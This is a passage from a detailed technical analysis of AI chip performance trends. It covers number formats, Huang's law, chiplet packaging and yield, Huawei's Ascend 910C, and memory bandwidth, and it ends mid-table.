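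Halving the number of bits in each value usually only doubles a chip's speed. Wires, registers and memory carry half as many bits, which saves only a factor of two, and the circuits that add up the products have to stay wide enough to avoid large rounding errors.

Del Sozzo and colleagues point out an exception, Nvidia's B300, a later version of the B200. It does about 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4-bit precision and 4,500 trillion at 8-bit precision, a ratio of 3.1. Nvidia has also cut back the 64-bit circuits that scientific computing relies on. A designer can gain AI speed by removing other functions, but these gains end once those functions are gone.

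Format names can also mislead. TF32 uses only 19 bits, not 32. Nvidia's claim that the A100 runs TF32 ten times as fast as the V100 runs FP32 therefore compares two levels of precision. FP32 speed rose by only 1.25× between the two chips.

### Training in 4 bits

FP4 can represent only 15 different values, the largest of which is 6. To make it usable, Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises the average storage to about 4.5 bits per number.

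Training a model in 4 bits is harder than running a finished one, because training depends on many small adjustments that a coarse format can round away. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that Nvidia researchers used the 4-bit format NVFP4 to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The model scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the same model trained in 8 bits had the same score after rounding. The researchers kept some sensitive layers in higher precision and rounded some numbers up or down at random, with probabilities that make the errors cancel out on average.

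This is good evidence that 4-bit training can work, although it comes from the company that sells the hardware, and a 12-billion-parameter model is small by frontier standards. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) is less favorable to 4-bit training. It fits a formula to 465 smaller training runs and finds that lower precision hurts a model in about the same way as having fewer parameters. It estimates that training at around 7 to 8 bits makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. If this holds for larger models, a developer who moves from 8 bits to 4 gets twice the operations but loses part of the gain to lower model quality. Nvidia's result suggests that better number formats and rounding can avoid much of this loss.

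Shorter number formats can't add much more to operations per second. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, worth about 8× at the usual rate of one doubling per halving. A 2-bit number can take only four values, and Epoch AI concludes that common formats have little or no room to shrink further. A forecast that extends a trend of shorter formats on each new chip assumes 2-bit and then 1-bit training, probably within a few generations.

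### Huang's law

The combined effect of these changes goes by the name "Huang's law", after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Epoch AI traces it to a claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which means doubling every 1.1 years. Nvidia has since claimed a thousandfold gain in ten years. Dally gave this breakdown at the Hot Chips conference in 2023:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
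| Shorter number formats | 16× |
| Complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5× |
| Sparsity | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× |

The factor for sparsity comes from skipping zeros. Since the A100, Nvidia's matrix units can run at double speed if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Nvidia reported virtually no loss of accuracy in finished models prepared this way, but called the use of sparsity in training an active area of research.

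How large the ten-year gain looks depends on the format. The K20X of 2012 did 3.9 trillion operations per second in 32 bits. Compared with this, the H100 is:

- 17 times as fast in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic
- about 250 times as fast in dense 16-bit arithmetic
- about 500 times as fast in dense 8-bit arithmetic
- about 1,000 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity.

Nvidia's thousandfold gain matches only the last of these. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize Huang's law for mixing formats, which they say produces an estimate of progress nearly double their own.

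Dally's 2.5× for manufacturing also understates how much the gain depended on transistors, because his accounting credits the large matrix units to "instructions". The H100 has about 11 times as many transistors as the K20X, and Nvidia could not have built so many of these units without them.

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) makes a general version of this argument. It divides the improvement in specialized chips, such as video decoders, graphics processors and Bitcoin miners, into a part due to better and more numerous transistors and a part due to better design. Most of the improvement came from the transistors, and the part due to design tended to level off once a field had matured. Specialization finds the best use of a given number of transistors, so when that number stops growing, designers eventually run out of ways to improve the design.

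AI chips had not reached such a limit in 2019, since the H100 doubled 16-bit speed per transistor three years later. The B200 and Rubin brought no further gain, which fits the argument better. But that is only two generations, and Nvidia was concentrating on 4-bit speed. It might have raised 16-bit speed further if customers had wanted it.

### Yearly growth in performance

Published growth rates for AI chips differ mainly because studies treat number formats and matrix units differently. The data usually come from Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, which covers more than 180 accelerators and was last updated in November 2026.

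| Quantity | Source | Yearly growth | Period | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip | Epoch AI | 1.6× | since 2015 | not stated |
| Peak per chip | Epoch AI | 1.36× | 2016–2025 | 16-bit, partly without matrix units |
| Peak per chip | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.62× | 2007–2025 | dense 16-bit; 32-bit before 2016 |
| Peak per dollar | Epoch AI | 1.49× | since 2023 | operations × bits |
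| Peak per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.41× | 2007–2025 | dense 16-bit; 32-bit before 2016 |
| Peak per watt | Epoch AI | 1.40× | to 2024 | 16-bit with matrix units |
| Peak per watt | Del Sozzo and colleagues, best GPU each year | 1.55× | 2007–2025 | dense 16-bit; 32-bit before 2016 |

Epoch AI's growth rate of 1.6× a year is close to that of Nvidia's best chips, measured by 16-bit speed with matrix units. From the P100 to the B300, 16-bit speed grew about 1.66× a year. Using each chip's fastest dense format instead would give about 2.0× a year, roughly the pace of Huang's law.

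The 1.36× figure is harder to interpret because the 16-bit series behind it mixes speeds with and without matrix units. It lists the H100 at 130 trillion operations per second without them, but the B200 at 2,200 trillion with them. A fit to this series therefore doesn't describe either kind of arithmetic.

Older fits gave slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated that performance doubled every 2.3 years, or grew about 1.35× a year. Epoch AI's announcement of its hardware database put growth in raw operations at about 20% a year, and listed matrix units and shorter number formats as further improvements. The 20% is close to the growth per die from the H100 to Rubin, when neither matrix units nor shorter formats contributed.

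### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. This estimate covers all AI chips sold in each quarter, weighted by spending and adjusted for inflation. The 90% confidence interval in the underlying Epoch AI analysis is 1.36× to 1.66× a year.

This analysis multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that does twice as many operations at half the length therefore scores no higher, which removes most, but not all, of the gain from shorter formats. Epoch AI gives Nvidia's GB300 about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200, although the two have the same 16-bit speed. The most likely reason is that the analysis uses the GB300's 4-bit peak, which is more than twice its 8-bit peak. The GB300 accounted for about half of spending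 in the last quarter of 2025, and using the chip's 8-bit speed would have made the average for that quarter almost a fifth lower.

The 49% also reflects changes in what customers bought. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to Blackwell chips such as the GB200. Extending the trend assumes that they will make another such switch soon enough to sustain it.

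Performance per dollar depends on price as much as speed. Google's TPU v6e gets almost six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 gets more than four times, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI counts only what Google and Amazon pay to have their chips made, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. If competition lowered that margin, performance per dollar would rise even without better technology.

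For longer periods, Epoch AI still gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 1.32× a year, almost the same as its older estimate of 2.46 years for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, measured at 32-bit precision. GPUs used in machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that part of the faster improvement came from researchers choosing better GPUs over time.

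The choice of number format can change a comparison between chips. Epoch AI states that the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. These figures imply that the H100 is about a hundred times as fast, which is roughly right if the H100's speed is measured in 8-bit format and the P100's in 16-bit. If both are measured in 16-bit, the H100 does only about eight times as much computation per dollar.

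For a long-range forecast, 1.3 to 1.4× a year is safer than 1.49× because it covers several generations of chips, though it still includes the one-time gain from matrix units. Adding a separate gain for shorter formats would count that gain twice if the estimate of algorithmic efficiency already includes it.

### Performance per watt

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measured energy efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic with matrix units and found that it doubled every two years. Epoch AI's overview from November 2026 also gives growth of 40% a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years. These two figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. An older Epoch AI estimate for GPUs in general also gave a doubling time of 2.7 years.

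Efficiency gains in Nvidia's main chips are closer to the lower rate. The A100 does 0.78 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, the H100 1.41 trillion and the B200, at 1,000 watts, about 2.25 trillion. This is a 2.9-fold gain from 2020 to 2024, or 1.30× a year.

Performance per watt has grown more slowly than performance per chip because each generation of chips uses more power. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the power draw of the best GPU has risen 8.6% a year since 2007, from 171 watts to 1,100. An operator with a fixed supply of electricity can't benefit from the performance gained by drawing more power. If performance per watt grows 1.3 to 1.4× a year, replacing old chips with new ones would double the 16-bit speed of that operator's data center every 2.1 to 2.6 years.

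## Chiplets: logic and memory made separately and joined

Transistor density is growing by only about 7% a year, so the quickest way to get more transistors into a package is to put more silicon in it. Chipmakers do this with chiplets, which are dies designed to work together in one package as a single chip. Splitting a chip also lets them make each part on the process that suits it best. Packages have become much more powerful this way, but a forecaster has to separate the gains due to better use of silicon from those due to more silicon.

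### Why one process doesn't suit every circuit

Logic circuits gain the most from a new node because they need fast transistors and many layers of wiring. SRAM can be made on the same process, but its cells have hardly shrunk since N5, so a cache on the newest node takes up expensive area for little benefit.

DRAM, the memory in an HBM stack, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor behind a single transistor. The charge leaks away, so memory makers design the transistor for low leakage instead of speed. They also build tall, narrow capacitors, which require steps that an ordinary logic process lacks. In return, they need only one transistor per bit, compared with six for SRAM. Even on N2, four gigabytes of SRAM would fill a die of the maximum size.

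Input-output (I/O) circuits, which send signals off the chip, benefit least from a new node. Their size often depends on the area that the external connections need, and *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation*, by Loh and Swaminathan, reports that many I/O circuits shrink little or not at all. The trade site 3D InCites makes the same point about analog circuits.

A single die therefore uses expensive leading-edge area for circuits that don't need it. In AMD's first Epyc server processors, the processor cores took up only 56% of the die, according to Tech Design Forum's *Scaling costs tip balance toward chiplets for AMD server processors*. For the second generation, AMD put the cores on small 7 nm dies and moved the memory controllers and I/O to a separate 12 nm die. If the other 44% moved off the leading-edge wafer, that wafer would supply about 1.8 times as many processors (1 ÷ 0.56), ignoring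 the area needed for links between the dies. A designer can get this gain only once, because afterwards the leading-edge wafer holds little besides logic.

### Ways of joining dies

The simplest way to join dies is to mount them side by side on the package substrate, a small circuit board made of organic material. Its wires are coarse, and Loh and Swaminathan put the capacity of a typical link at a few tens of gigabytes per second. Memory inside the package needs hundreds of gigabytes per second.

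TSMC's CoWoS adds a layer of much finer wiring, called an interposer, between the dies and the substrate. The original form of CoWoS uses a silicon interposer, which has room for thousands of parallel wires between neighbouring dies. AMD's MI100 used one to get 1.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) from four memory stacks.

A silicon interposer has to lie under every die, so a large package needs an interposer bigger than the reticle limit, which the manufacturer must make by stitching several exposures together. Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) avoids this by setting small silicon bridges into the substrate only where two dies meet. AMD used a similar bridge in the MI200. According to Loh and Swaminathan, a bridge gives the dies an electrical interface very similar to an interposer's, so its connection density and energy per bit should be similar.

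Manufacturers can also stack dies vertically, joining them either with microbumps, which are tiny dots of solder, or by hybrid bonding, which fuses the dies' copper pads directly and allows much closer spacing. TSMC sells this kind of vertical stacking as SoIC. The figures in the first two rows below come from Smith, Loh and colleagues (2024), *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision*, and the SoIC spacings come from TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). The number of connections per square millimetre assumes a square grid.

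| Connection | Spacing (µm) | Connections per mm² | Energy per bit (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, microbumps (AMD MI300A) | 35 | 800 | 0.4 |
| Stacked, hybrid bonding (AMD MI300A) | 9 | 12,300 | no figure |
| Stacked, SoIC in 2025 | 6 | 27,800 | about 0.08 (estimate) |
| Stacked, SoIC planned for 2029 | 4.5 | 49,400 | no figure |

The estimate of 0.08 picojoules applies TSMC's claim of five times greater energy efficiency to AMD's side-by-side link, which may not be the link TSMC used for comparison. *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview* (Nenni, 2026) reports that TSMC also claims up to 56 times the connection density of side-by-side methods. At a spacing of 6 µm, this ratio implies that TSMC was comparing against microbumps about 45 µm apart. Against AMD's bumps, which are 35 µm apart, the advantage would be about 34-fold.

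Even the side-by-side link uses little energy. Sending data across one such link at the MI300A's peak memory bandwidth of 5.3 TB/s would take about 17 watts, compared with the 760 watts Epoch AI lists for the whole chip.

Wafer-scale assembly extends the side-by-side approach. TSMC's SoW-X (system on wafer), planned for 2029, would cover 40 reticles, or about 340 cm², half the area of a 300 mm wafer. Neighbouring dies would still connect sideways, so the side-by-side figures are the best available guide to its connection density and energy per bit. Wafer-scale assembly lets data travel between many more dies without leaving the fine wiring.

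### AMD's MI300

AMD's MI300 series combines several of these methods. According to AMD's white paper on the design, the MI300X has eight compute dies made on TSMC's 5 nm process, stacked in pairs on four base dies made on the older 6 nm process. The base dies contain 256 megabytes of cache, the memory interfaces and the I/O. An interposer underneath connects the base dies to one another and to eight HBM stacks, which hold 192 gigabytes.

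SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI300 Taming the Hype* puts each base die at about 370 mm², so the four together cover nearly 1,500 mm², well above the reticle limit. AMD needed a long outer edge as well as a large area, because the memory stacks and external links attach along the sides.

AMD can also reuse the dies. The MI300A, a version for supercomputers, uses the same base die design but replaces two of the compute dies with three CPU dies.

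Mixed packages make transistor counts a worse guide to speed. The MI300X has 153 billion transistors (AMD conference presentation, 2024), 1.9 times as many as the H100, but its 16-bit peak of 1,307 trillion operations per second is only 1.3 times the H100's. It therefore performs about 8,500 operations per second per transistor, compared with 12,400 for the H100. This is partly because the base dies contain no matrix units and the compute dies include large 64-bit circuits for scientific work.

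### Traffic, heat and warping

AMD considered and rejected two earlier designs for the Frontier supercomputer, which ended up with separate packages. Smith and colleagues explain that one design stacked memory on compute dies, which would have produced more heat than cooling systems of the time could remove. The other placed the dies side by side but reused an I/O die from AMD's server processors. This left the two GPU dies far apart, with links too slow for either to make full use of the other's memory.

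Slow links also complicate software. The MI250X has two compute dies, but AMD presented them to programs as two separate accelerators because the link between them was much slower than memory. In the MI300X, the links across the middle of the package carry 4.8 or 6 TB/s, depending on the direction, close to the 5.3 TB/s of its memory. Schedulers on each compute die divide up the work, so a program can treat the package as one GPU.

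Fewer dies can be better, even when the links between them are fast. AMD went from four base dies to two for the later MI350 series, citing lower latency and better efficiency in its white paper on the series.

Heat limits stacking in particular. A white paper by AMD (2024) lists higher power per unit area as a drawback of chiplets. In a stack, heat from the lower die has to pass through the upper one to reach the cooler. The MI300 reduces this problem by having its hottest dies, the compute dies, on top. TSMC's planned stack of two A14 dies would be harder to cool if both did arithmetic.

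Warping gets worse as packages get wider, because silicon and the organic substrate expand by different amounts when heated. Suppose the difference is a plausible 10 parts per million per degree. A 14-reticle package is about 110 mm across, so cooling it by 200 degrees after soldering would produce a mismatch of about 0.2 mm, enough to bend the package or crack its joints. Manufacturers choose materials to reduce the mismatch, but TrendForce reports that shortages have forced them to buy from several suppliers whose materials behave differently.

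### What smaller dies do for yield

Yield is the usual argument for chiplets. If defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, a die of area *A* receives *AD* defects on average. The chance that it receives none is

$$Y = e^{-AD}.$$

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 45% for an 8 cm² die, about the size of the H100's, and 82% for a 2 cm² die. The manufacturer therefore uses 17.8 cm² of silicon for each good large die (8 ÷ 0.449) and 9.8 cm² for four good small ones (4 × 2 ÷ 0.819), a saving of 45%.

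This saving depends on testing the dies before joining them. With four untested dies, the chance that all of them work is 0.819⁴, or 45%, the same as for the large die. Testing also lets the manufacturer choose which dies to combine so that finished processors vary less in performance, according to AMD's conference slides *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (2024).

Several costs reduce the saving. The table below assumes that:

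- links between the dies add 10% to the area of each small die
- joining the dies ruins 2% of packages
- 80% of the original area consists of repeated units that the designer can switch off if they are faulty.

| Silicon per good product (cm²) | One large die | Four small dies |
|---|---|---|
| Only perfect dies sold | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| With area for links | 17.8 | 11.0 |
| With assembly loss as well | 17.8 | 11.2 |
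| With partly disabled dies also sold | 9.4 | 9.5 |

In the last row, the advantage disappears. A defect now ruins a die only if it hits the part that has no spares, which covers 1.6 cm² of the large die and 0.6 cm² of each small one, including its links. Both designs end up with some disabled units, so the comparison is fair if the designer includes enough spares. This helps explain why Nvidia, which builds spare SMs into its chips, has been able to keep making dies near the reticle limit. AMD also includes spares and disables 2 of the 40 compute units on each MI300X die.

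AMD's estimate for the first Epyc processor is much more favorable to chiplets. The Next Platform reports that a single-die version would have measured 777 mm². The four dies AMD used totalled 852 mm², about 10% more, but AMD estimated their final cost at 0.59 times that of the single-die version. The simple yield formula gives the same ratio at about 0.11 defects per square centimetre, so the example above is realistic for a mature process. How much of that saving would remain for a GPU depends on how many partly faulty dies the designer can sell.

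The formula also makes large dies look somewhat worse than they are, because real defects tend to cluster. Several often land on one die and none on others. Loh and Swaminathan use a textbook formula, 1/(1 + *AD*)^*N*, in which *N* depends on the process. With *N* = 1, the large die's yield is 56% instead of 45%, and the saving on perfect dies falls from 45% to 33%.

### TSMC's packaging roadmap

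TSMC gives the size of a CoWoS package as the area of its wiring layer, in multiples of the reticle limit. The sizes and dates below come from TSMC, and the figures for memory stacks in 2029 come from Nenni.

| Package | Production | Area (cm²) | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, 5.5 reticles | now | 47 | not stated |
| CoWoS, 14 reticles | 2028 | 120 | about 10 large compute dies, 20 HBM stacks |
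| CoWoS, over 14 reticles | 2029 | over 120 | up to 24 HBM stacks |
| SoW-X, 40 reticles | 2029 | 343 | up to 64 HBM stacks |

The dies and HBM stacks fit within the 14-reticle package's 120 cm². Ten dies at the reticle limit would cover about 86 cm², and the HBM stacks, at roughly 1 cm² each, would add about 20 cm², for a total of about 106 cm².

According to TrendForce, TSMC's head of advanced packaging, Jun He, said in August 2026 that yields for the 5.5-reticle package were consistently above 98% and sometimes reached 99%. This is TSMC's statement about its own product, and the figure doesn't count dies that failed testing before assembly. High yields will also be harder to maintain as packages grow. A 14-reticle package has about 30 large components. If 99.9% of placements succeed, 97% of packages work, but if 99% succeed, only 74% do. Each failure can also waste good dies and expensive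 memory.

Intel's plans are similar. The company says EMIB-T, its newest bridge technology, allows a total area of more than 6 reticles today and will allow more than 12 by 2028.

In 2024, *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, by TSMC's then chairman Mark Liu and chief scientist Philip Wong, predicted a GPU with more than a trillion transistors within a decade. TSMC's roadmap would get there much sooner, with a ten-die package in 2028. Nvidia's Rubin has 168 billion transistors per die, so six such dies would be enough to pass a trillion, and ten would have about 1.7 trillion.

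Reaching a trillion transistors this way doesn't require much progress in the transistors themselves. The H100 had 80 billion, so the increase is 12.5-fold. Using six dies provides a factor of 6, and the other factor of about 2.1 comes from fitting more transistors on each die, which Rubin already does. Liu and Wong also claim that a system's capability is directly proportional to its number of transistors, but the MI300X is a counterexample, at least for peak speed.

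Their article also gives a reason to be careful with dates. It described CoWoS as able to hold up to six reticles' worth of compute dies plus a dozen memory stacks, but two years later the largest package TSMC reported producing was 5.5 reticles, including memory.

### Growth per package and growth per wafer

A package with five times as many dies uses about five times as much wafer area. Larger packages therefore don't by themselves increase the amount of compute the world can produce. The capacity added in a year is

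$$\text{added FLOP/s} = \text{packages} \times \frac{\text{dies}}{\text{package}} \times \frac{\text{FLOP/s}}{\text{die}} = \text{wafers} \times \frac{\text{good dies}}{\text{wafer}} \times \frac{\text{FLOP/s}}{\text{die}}.$$

The number of dies per package drops out. Suppose 10,000 wafers supply 60 good dies each, and each die performs 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, as in Rubin:

| Dies per package | Packages | FLOP/s per package | Total FLOP/s |
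|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 2 | 300,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 60,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

Nenni reports a projection that the number of compute transistors in one CoWoS package will grow by up to 48 times between 2024 and 2029, or 2.2× a year. Even if the dies went all the way from N5 to A14 and contained only logic, their transistor density would rise only about 2.3-fold (1.6 × 1.2 × 1.2). The remaining factor of about 21 has to come from more compute silicon in each package, side by side or stacked.

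The mistake is easy to make with past data too. From the H100 to Rubin, speed grew 1.4× a year per package but 1.2× a year per die. A forecaster who multiplied growth in wafer output by the per-package rate instead of the per-die rate would overestimate total compute by a factor of about 2.4 after five years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. Larger packages can't account for that growth either, which required more dies, faster dies, or both.

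A forecast that starts from a number of packages should use growth per package, but that number has to account for package size, because larger packages use more packaging capacity. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer of CoWoS wiring has room for at most 14 packages if each covers 5.5 reticles, or 5 if each covers 14.

Joining dies brings some gains per wafer. Better yield can save up to 45% of the silicon in the example above, although selling partly disabled dies can reduce the saving to nothing. Moving I/O and cache to an older node frees leading-edge wafers but uses more of the older ones. Both are one-time gains, so a forecast shouldn't include them in a yearly growth rate. Shorter data paths can raise utilization and leave more of the power budget for arithmetic, but they don't raise peak FLOP/s.

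### Huawei's Ascend 910C

Huawei is a hard test of how far extra dies can replace denser ones, because it has little choice but to rely on them. TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips under US pressure. Huawei's supplier is now SMIC, China's leading foundry, which uses a 7 nm-class process without EUV and gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC does on equivalent nodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

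The Ascend 910C joins two identical compute dies with eight memory stacks, according to Huawei's paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). *有钱也买不到？* ("Can't buy it even with money?"), an article by 佳明 (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng, identifies the dies as two 910B chips, the previous model.

In Epoch AI's sales data, a 910B counts as about 0.35 H100e and a 910C as about 0.77. The 910C is 2.2 times as powerful as a 910B, but two separate 910Bs would come to 0.71 H100e. The gain per die is therefore only about 9%, which is within the uncertainty of the estimates. The 910C is also rated at 700 watts, compared with 800 for two 910Bs.

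The ifeng article reports that the 910C has about 53 billion transistors, roughly as many as the A100 had on a single die in 2020. This number may count only one of the 910C's two dies. The efficiency figures in Huawei's paper imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 750 trillion 16-bit operations if speed halves as usual. If the 910C had only 53 billion transistors in total, it would do more operations per transistor than the H100.

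Huawei makes up for weaker packages by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of these chips across 16 racks, with less than a 3% loss of bandwidth between eight-chip nodes. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 two-die packages in one rack. The ratios for performance, memory and power are from 佳明, who cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for part of the comparison.

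| CloudMatrix 384 relative to GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Compute dies | 5.3 |
| 16-bit performance | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 |
| Power (reported) | about 4 |
| Dies per unit of performance | 3.1 |
| Power per unit of performance | about 2.4 |

Huawei can therefore build a faster system than Nvidia's from much weaker chips, but it needs about three times as many dies and more than twice as much electricity for the same performance. Li Junfeng, a Huawei vice president, has said that electricity is not a limiting factor in China.

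Wafers are harder to replace. The ifeng article puts SMIC's yield for the 910C at about 40% in early 2025. If Nvidia can sell 80% of its dies and the dies are about the same size, Huawei would need roughly six times as much wafer area as Nvidia for the same 16-bit performance. SMIC's yield may have improved since then, but even with equal yields Huawei would need about three times the area.

Peak speed may also overstate what the chips can do in practice. Huawei's paper reports more output per unit of peak speed than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800, but it tested only one model, DeepSeek-R1, using software Huawei had tuned for this system. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend chips, found that a widely used program for running models supported only some of the features on Ascend that it supports on Nvidia hardware,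 and which ones depended on the version. Leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mainly for inference, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

Huawei is continuing with the same strategy. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of 15,488 chips with optical links, and Huawei says it will soon be able to connect up to 100,000. In May 2026, Huawei announced what it calls the "Tao law", a plan to improve performance through whole-system design instead of denser nodes (HK01's *台積電斷供逼華為另闢戰線 昇騰950突圍*). Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan argues that multi-die packages, rack design and optical networks are narrowing Huawei's gap with Nvidia.

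That is plausible for a single system, but it doesn't solve the shortage of chips. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reports that the 910C had sold out in China by August 2026 and that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. Each 910C also needs 128 gigabytes of HBM, and Huawei has long depended on outside suppliers for that memory.

Counting dies as packages would hide the shortage. MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a plan to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend chips. The 910Cs would use 1.2 million of those dies, two per package. At the 910C's conversion rate, 1.6 million dies equal about 0.6 million H100e, but a forecaster who mistook them for packages would get 1.2 million H100e.

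## Memory bandwidth in training and inference

A chip reaches its peak FLOP/s only if its arithmetic units always have data to work on. The data comes from memory, and in many uses of AI it arrives too slowly. The chip's useful work then depends less on its peak FLOP/s than on its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can move between memory and the arithmetic units.

### The roofline model

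The roofline model estimates how long a task takes from two limits:

$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bandwidth}}\right)$$

It uses the larger of the two times rather than their sum, because a chip can fetch the next data while processing the current data.

A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from memory. If this is lower than the chip's ratio of peak FLOP/s to memory bandwidth, bandwidth limits the task's speed; otherwise, peak FLOP/s does. The H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so its ratio is 295 operations per byte.

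Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, give the intensity of a matrix multiplication. Multiplying an *m*×*d* matrix of weights (a model's parameters) by the data for *L* tokens takes 2*mdL* operations and moves *md* + *dL* + *mL* numbers. At two bytes per number, the intensity is

$$\frac{2mdL}{2(md + dL + mL)} \text{ operations per byte}.$$

For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights on an H100, this gives:

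| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 256 | 241 | 82% |
| 8,192 | 2,731 | 100% |

The chip has to read the whole matrix in every case. With more tokens, it does more arithmetic for each weight it reads.

### Training, reading and generating

Developers train models on many tokens at once, so arithmetic and communication between chips usually limit training speed. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model generates a lot of text during training.

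Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, so arithmetic is usually the limit here too. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token it generates for a single user, the chip reads all the weights the model uses and does only about two operations with each. A model with 70 billion parameters in an 8-bit format takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). An H100 could therefore generate at most 48 tokens per second for one user (3,350 GB per second ÷ 70 GB), however fast its arithmetic units were.

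Operators reduce the memory bandwidth bottleneck by batching, or generating answers for many users at once so that they share each reading of the weights. This slows generation for each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two benchmark results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 platform. With 5 requests at a time, the platform generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 tokens per second, but only 32 per user. A forecast of tokens per second therefore needs to state the speed per user.

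Each user needs a separate KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each token the model has read so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In most current models, the chip reads the user's whole cache for every new token. The caches also take up memory. Zhao and Liu point out that a coding agent's context, the text it has to keep track of, can grow to 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million. Memory may then have room for only a few users' caches, which leaves the batch too small to use the chip well. The basic roofline model doesn't include this capacity limit.

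The H200 uses the same compute die as the H100 but has more memory, so comparing the two shows how much memory can affect throughput. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 achieves up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its bandwidth is only 1.43 times as high, so the rest of the gain probably comes from its larger memory capacity. If the model runs on one chip in 8 bits, its weights leave 10 GB free for caches on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200.

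### HBM from generation to generation

An HBM stack's bandwidth is its number of data connections times the speed of each. Memory makers build the stacks from DRAM, which has its own manufacturing process, so HBM improves on a different schedule from logic. The speeds below come from the industry standards, except for HBM3E, where they are typical of what memory makers offer. The capacities are for the stacks in the named chip.

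| Generation | Early chip | Connections | Gigabits per second each | GB/s per stack | GB per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | AMD Fury X (2015) | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 1 |
| HBM2 | P100 (2016) | 1,024 | 2.0 | 256 | 4 |
| HBM2E | A100, 80 GB version (2020) | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 16 |
| HBM3 | H100 (2022) | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 16 |
| HBM3E | H200 (2024) | 1,024 | about 9.6 | about 1,200 | 24 |
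| HBM4 | AMD MI455X (2026) | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 36 |

Bandwidth per stack grew eightfold in the ten years from HBM2 to HBM4, or 1.23× a year, and capacity grew ninefold. HBM4 reached that bandwidth by doubling the number of connections.

Chips don't always run their memory stacks at the standard speed. The H100's five stacks deliver 0.67 TB/s each. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* lists 432 GB and 23.3 TB/s for the MI455X, or 1.94 TB/s for each of its 12 stacks.

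Bandwidth per package has grown faster than bandwidth per stack because packages now hold more stacks. The table compares bandwidth per package with the 16-bit speeds given earlier. The memory figures for the H200 and B200 are from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the others are Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Operations per byte |
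|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 | 0.73 | 16 | 29 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.90 | 16 | 139 |
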